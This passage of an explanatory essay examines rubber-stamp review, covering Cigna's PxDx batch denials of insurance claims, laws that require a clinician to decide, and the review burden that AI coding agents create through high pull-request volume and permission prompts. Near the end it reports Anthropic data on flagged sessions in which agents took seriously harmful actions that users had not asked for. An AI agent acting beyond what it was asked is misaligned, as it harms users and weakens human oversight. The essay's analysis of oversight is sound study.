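American health plans generally cover only care that is "medically necessary". After treating a patient, a doctor or hospital sends the insurer a claim with codes for the illness and the treatment. For some costly treatments, the doctor must first get the insurer's approval, which is called prior authorisation. Software checks the codes and pays most routine claims. When the insurer doubts that care was necessary, a nurse traditionally screens the case and one of the insurer's own doctors, called a medical director, decides it. A patient who loses can appeal to the insurer and then usually to an independent reviewer.

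Delay matters most for prior authorisation, because the patient may be waiting for treatment. After treatment, delay only holds up a payment. Under California law, a health plan has up to 72 hours to decide an urgent request, five business days for an ordinary one and 30 days for a claim after treatment, and a doctor can read a file in any of those periods.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. According to internal records, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. Spending 15 minutes on each would have required more than 200 doctors working full time over the same two months.

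Cigna's PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checked each treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. Former employees said doctors then signed denials for the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

One of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

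Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. According to a statement quoted in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

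Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, so the 1.2-second figure remains largely unchallenged. But the records don't show how many of the denials were wrong, or how many claims the same system approved.

### Why nobody opened the file

Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim the traditional way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, said it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims than to review them.

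In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time, it paid for every such test without looking at the file. It estimated that PxDx would turn down about 17,800 of these claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At an assumed $200 each, traditional reviews of the same claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna stood to save, whereas 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time costs 5 cents at $150 an hour.

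Nobody read these claims before PxDx, so it didn't replace careful human review. Cigna used it to change the automatic decision from approval to denial.

Mistakes also cost the insurer very little. Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. If it wrongly refuses to cover a $350 test and loses every appeal, it pays an average of $17.50 per mistake, and patients bear the other $332.50. Reading the file would cost money, and if Cigna found the mistake, it would also have to pay for the test. For plans that Cigna only administers, the saving goes mainly to the employer, but it also helps Cigna win the employer's business. The first section's test leaves out harm to people outside the firm, which is nearly all of the harm here.

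Competition does push insurers to make decisions cheaply, since an insurer that spends more on reviews has to charge more. But that pressure would be just as strong if every insurer took a month to answer.

### What the lawsuits have settled so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Some of their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the PxDx algorithm. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

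The judge was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let them try again, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also dismissed three of the six plaintiffs because PxDx hadn't handled their insurance claims. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admits that it used PxDx on "high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments" and that it used the system to decide whether some services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In an earlier filing, Cigna (2024) argued that the system simply checks whether a plan covers a treatment, and that no plaintiff had pointed to a denial that broke a plan's terms.

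The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows how slowly the case is moving. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning its staff. The court had set the trial for November 2027. More than three years after the investigation, no court has ruled on whether the 1.2-second reviews were lawful.

### Requiring a clinician to decide

California's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, forbids health plans to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another competent clinician must decide, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Regulators can impose penalties, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

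California already reserved these denials for clinicians, and a doctor at Cigna did sign each one. The new law also specifies what the clinician must consider, and signing a batch of unopened files would clearly not meet that requirement. But it sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases a day. A doctor could open each file, glance at the software's recommendation and agree, much as Citigroup's trader clicked through the warnings.

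The ban on software covers denials, delays and changes, which seems to leave insurers free to approve care automatically. This isn't certain, because another sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians. If insurers can automate approvals, the law makes denials more expensive to process than approvals. For a test like the one that saved Cigna $135 per denial, the cheapest way to comply may be to pay for everyone's test again. Patients would benefit, though premiums would have to cover some unnecessary tests.

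Several other states passed similar laws in 2025. Texas barred automated systems from making these denials, even in part. Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, addresses rubber-stamping more directly by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement. But state insurance laws generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' claims itself, and most Americans insured through work are in such plans.

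Federal rules matter most for Medicare, the government's insurance for older people. Private insurers run the part called Medicare Advantage. Under guidance from 2024, these insurers may use algorithms but must base each decision on the individual patient. Since January 2026, they have had to answer ordinary prior-authorisation requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours, and to publish figures on their denials.

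Also in January 2026, Medicare began a six-year pilot in six states that brings AI-assisted prior authorisation to some services in its traditional, government-run part. A clinician has to make every denial. But the clinicians work for the technology companies that run the reviews, and those companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they gain when a denial stands.

### What denial and appeal figures can show

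In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior-authorisation requests, according to an analysis of federal data by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. ProPublica reports that the chair of a House committee cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent in a letter asking Cigna about PxDx.

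People who appeal probably have the strongest cases, so the share of appeals that succeed, often read as an error rate, probably overstates how many refusals were wrong. Of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 were appealed and 96 were reversed. The error rate was therefore about 10 percent if all the unappealed refusals were correct, and about 82 percent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. Even the lower figure may be slightly too high, because some appeals succeed only after the doctor sends a missing document.

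A lawsuit against UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict has the same problem. The 90 percent error rate cited in the complaint applies to denials that patients appealed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

There is some evidence that software increases refusals. A Senate committee report, summarised by the insurance broker NFP, linked claims software to a surge in denials of care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this care rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The timing is consistent with software causing the rise, but 2020 is a poor baseline because many insurers relaxed their rules early in the pandemic.

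Laws about medical necessity also do not affect most denials. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports that one reason for California's law was a nurses' union estimate that insurers deny about 26 percent of claims. Insurers selling through the federal marketplace reported denying 19 percent of in-network claims in 2023, but only about 6 percent of those denials were for lack of medical necessity. The rest were for reasons such as paperwork errors and treatments the plan excluded.

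### Two approval steps in AI-written software

Software companies traditionally check a change when it is finished. The developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the new code into the product. A colleague reads the code, asks for corrections if needed, and approves it.

AI coding agents add an earlier approval step. An agent may stop mid-task to ask permission to run a command or change a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that the developer then has to judge both what the command would do and whether it fits the task. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) adds that some actions leave no trace in the finished code. If a command deletes data, for example, a colleague who later reads the pull request won't see that it happened.

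### When code arrives twice as fast

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

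It came close to the target in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before, and the added ones were larger. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. When people still reviewed the code, they increasingly approved it without comment.

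A simple model from queueing theory shows why reviewers came under such pressure. Suppose a team can review an average of 10 pull requests a day, and λ arrive each day at random times. If review times also vary randomly, the average time from request to approval, in days, is

W = 1 / (10 − λ)

Approval takes half a day on average with 8 requests a day, and two days with 9.5. If AI doubles the original 8 to 16, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 6 requests a day and reaches 120 after 20 working days. The team then has to hire reviewers, accept less code, spend less time on each request or let some through unread. The reviewers are now the slowest part of the process, even though no customer or competitor has set a new deadline.

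This is a different problem from Cigna's. Suppose a 30-minute code review costs $50, a serious fault costs the company $5,000, and a reviewer catches 30 percent of such faults. Review is then worth the money if more than about one pull request in 30 contains such a fault, which is quite plausible for new features. The company in the study could probably have justified careful reviews on cost, but it didn't have twice as many people who knew the code.

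Other evidence confirms that the volume has grown. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, said agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). In a survey of reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 percent said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and a quarter called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

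The evidence on waiting times is less consistent. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use at the same companies, covering 22,000 developers. When AI use was high, the median time in review was 5.4 times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31 percent higher. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) both found that agents' pull requests merged faster than those written by people.

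These findings can all be true because Faros compared companies with their own past, while the other two studies compared agents with people. If the whole queue slows down, an agent's request can wait longer than it would have a year earlier and still merge before a person's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found that agents' requests were less likely to be reviewed, which can let them merge sooner, although the gap in review rates was narrowing.

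In the study by He and colleagues, the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat despite lighter review, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. But these rates include only faults that somebody has noticed, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually well prepared for AI.

Automated review hasn't solved the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) tested whether developers who used AI more for reviewing had less trouble keeping up, and found no evidence that it removes the difficulty. That may be because the developers with the most work are the quickest to try it.

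Some projects have limited the number of requests instead. Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts code only from its own maintainers. That keeps the queue short, but the project loses good contributions from outsiders.

### Fewer questions while the agent works

Developers have also been approving agents' commands with less attention. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The data are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, mostly because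 people had answered too fast. The survey is useful mainly because it is independent of the AI companies and its results are consistent with their data.

According to Anthropic, 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for a particular kind of command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly a fifth of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than two fifths, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier.

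Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and stopping it when they object, and some may be watching more closely than a beginner who approves every prompt. The default settings asked for approval each time, so part of the change may just be people setting the program up the way they like.

Labour cost and queues both limit human approval of AI-written software. An approval prompt takes only seconds to answer, but there can be hundreds a day, and the agent does nothing while it waits. In the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run at once.

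Anthropic now has an automated check approve most commands by default. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, an AI model graded the sessions, and Anthropic sells the product. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's security results. He would rather set limits in advance by keeping agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

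Wu and colleagues found a similar preference when they asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. More than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or undo.

Companies that use the automated check still have people review finished work. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, agents work overnight and engineers review their pull requests in the morning. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also reports that users of the automated check produce about 25 percent more pull requests. This may be because keen users adopted the check first, but if the check is responsible, removing one approval step has given people more work to review at the next.

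### Three causes that look alike

An automated trade, a Cigna claim denial and an unread pull request can all look like decisions that hardly anyone considered, but their causes and remedies differ.

| Cause | Where it appears | What could restore review |
|---|---|---|
| Delay loses the deal | Fast trading | A rule that slows every firm |
| Review costs more than it saves the firm | Small insurance claims | A duty to review, or a higher price for mistakes |
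| Work arrives faster than people can review it | AI-written code | More reviewers, less code, or review of only the riskiest changes |

Cigna's doctors already had far more time than they used, so another month would have changed nothing. If each review had cost only a few cents, the situation would have been very different, though Cigna would still have had little reason to look for its own mistakes. Labour cost also rules out human review of online ads, but a wrongly denied claim does far more harm than a wasted ad.

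Lawmakers can do a lot about this second cause by requiring a clinician, as California has, or by making wrong denials expensive. Suppose an insurer had to pay a patient $1,000 for each denial that an outside reviewer reversed. Even if patients appealed only 5 percent of wrong denials, the average cost of a wrong denial would rise by as much as $50, enough to pay for 20 minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour.

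A law would do less to shorten a queue of code waiting for review. If it required a person to read every pull request, companies without enough reviewers would either fall behind or approve requests faster, and a signature wouldn't show how carefully the reviewer had read the code. Software companies have more control over the queue because they decide how much code to produce. The company in He and colleagues' study set its own target and counted every merged pull request towards it, whether or not anyone had read the code. It could have counted only those a person had properly reviewed.
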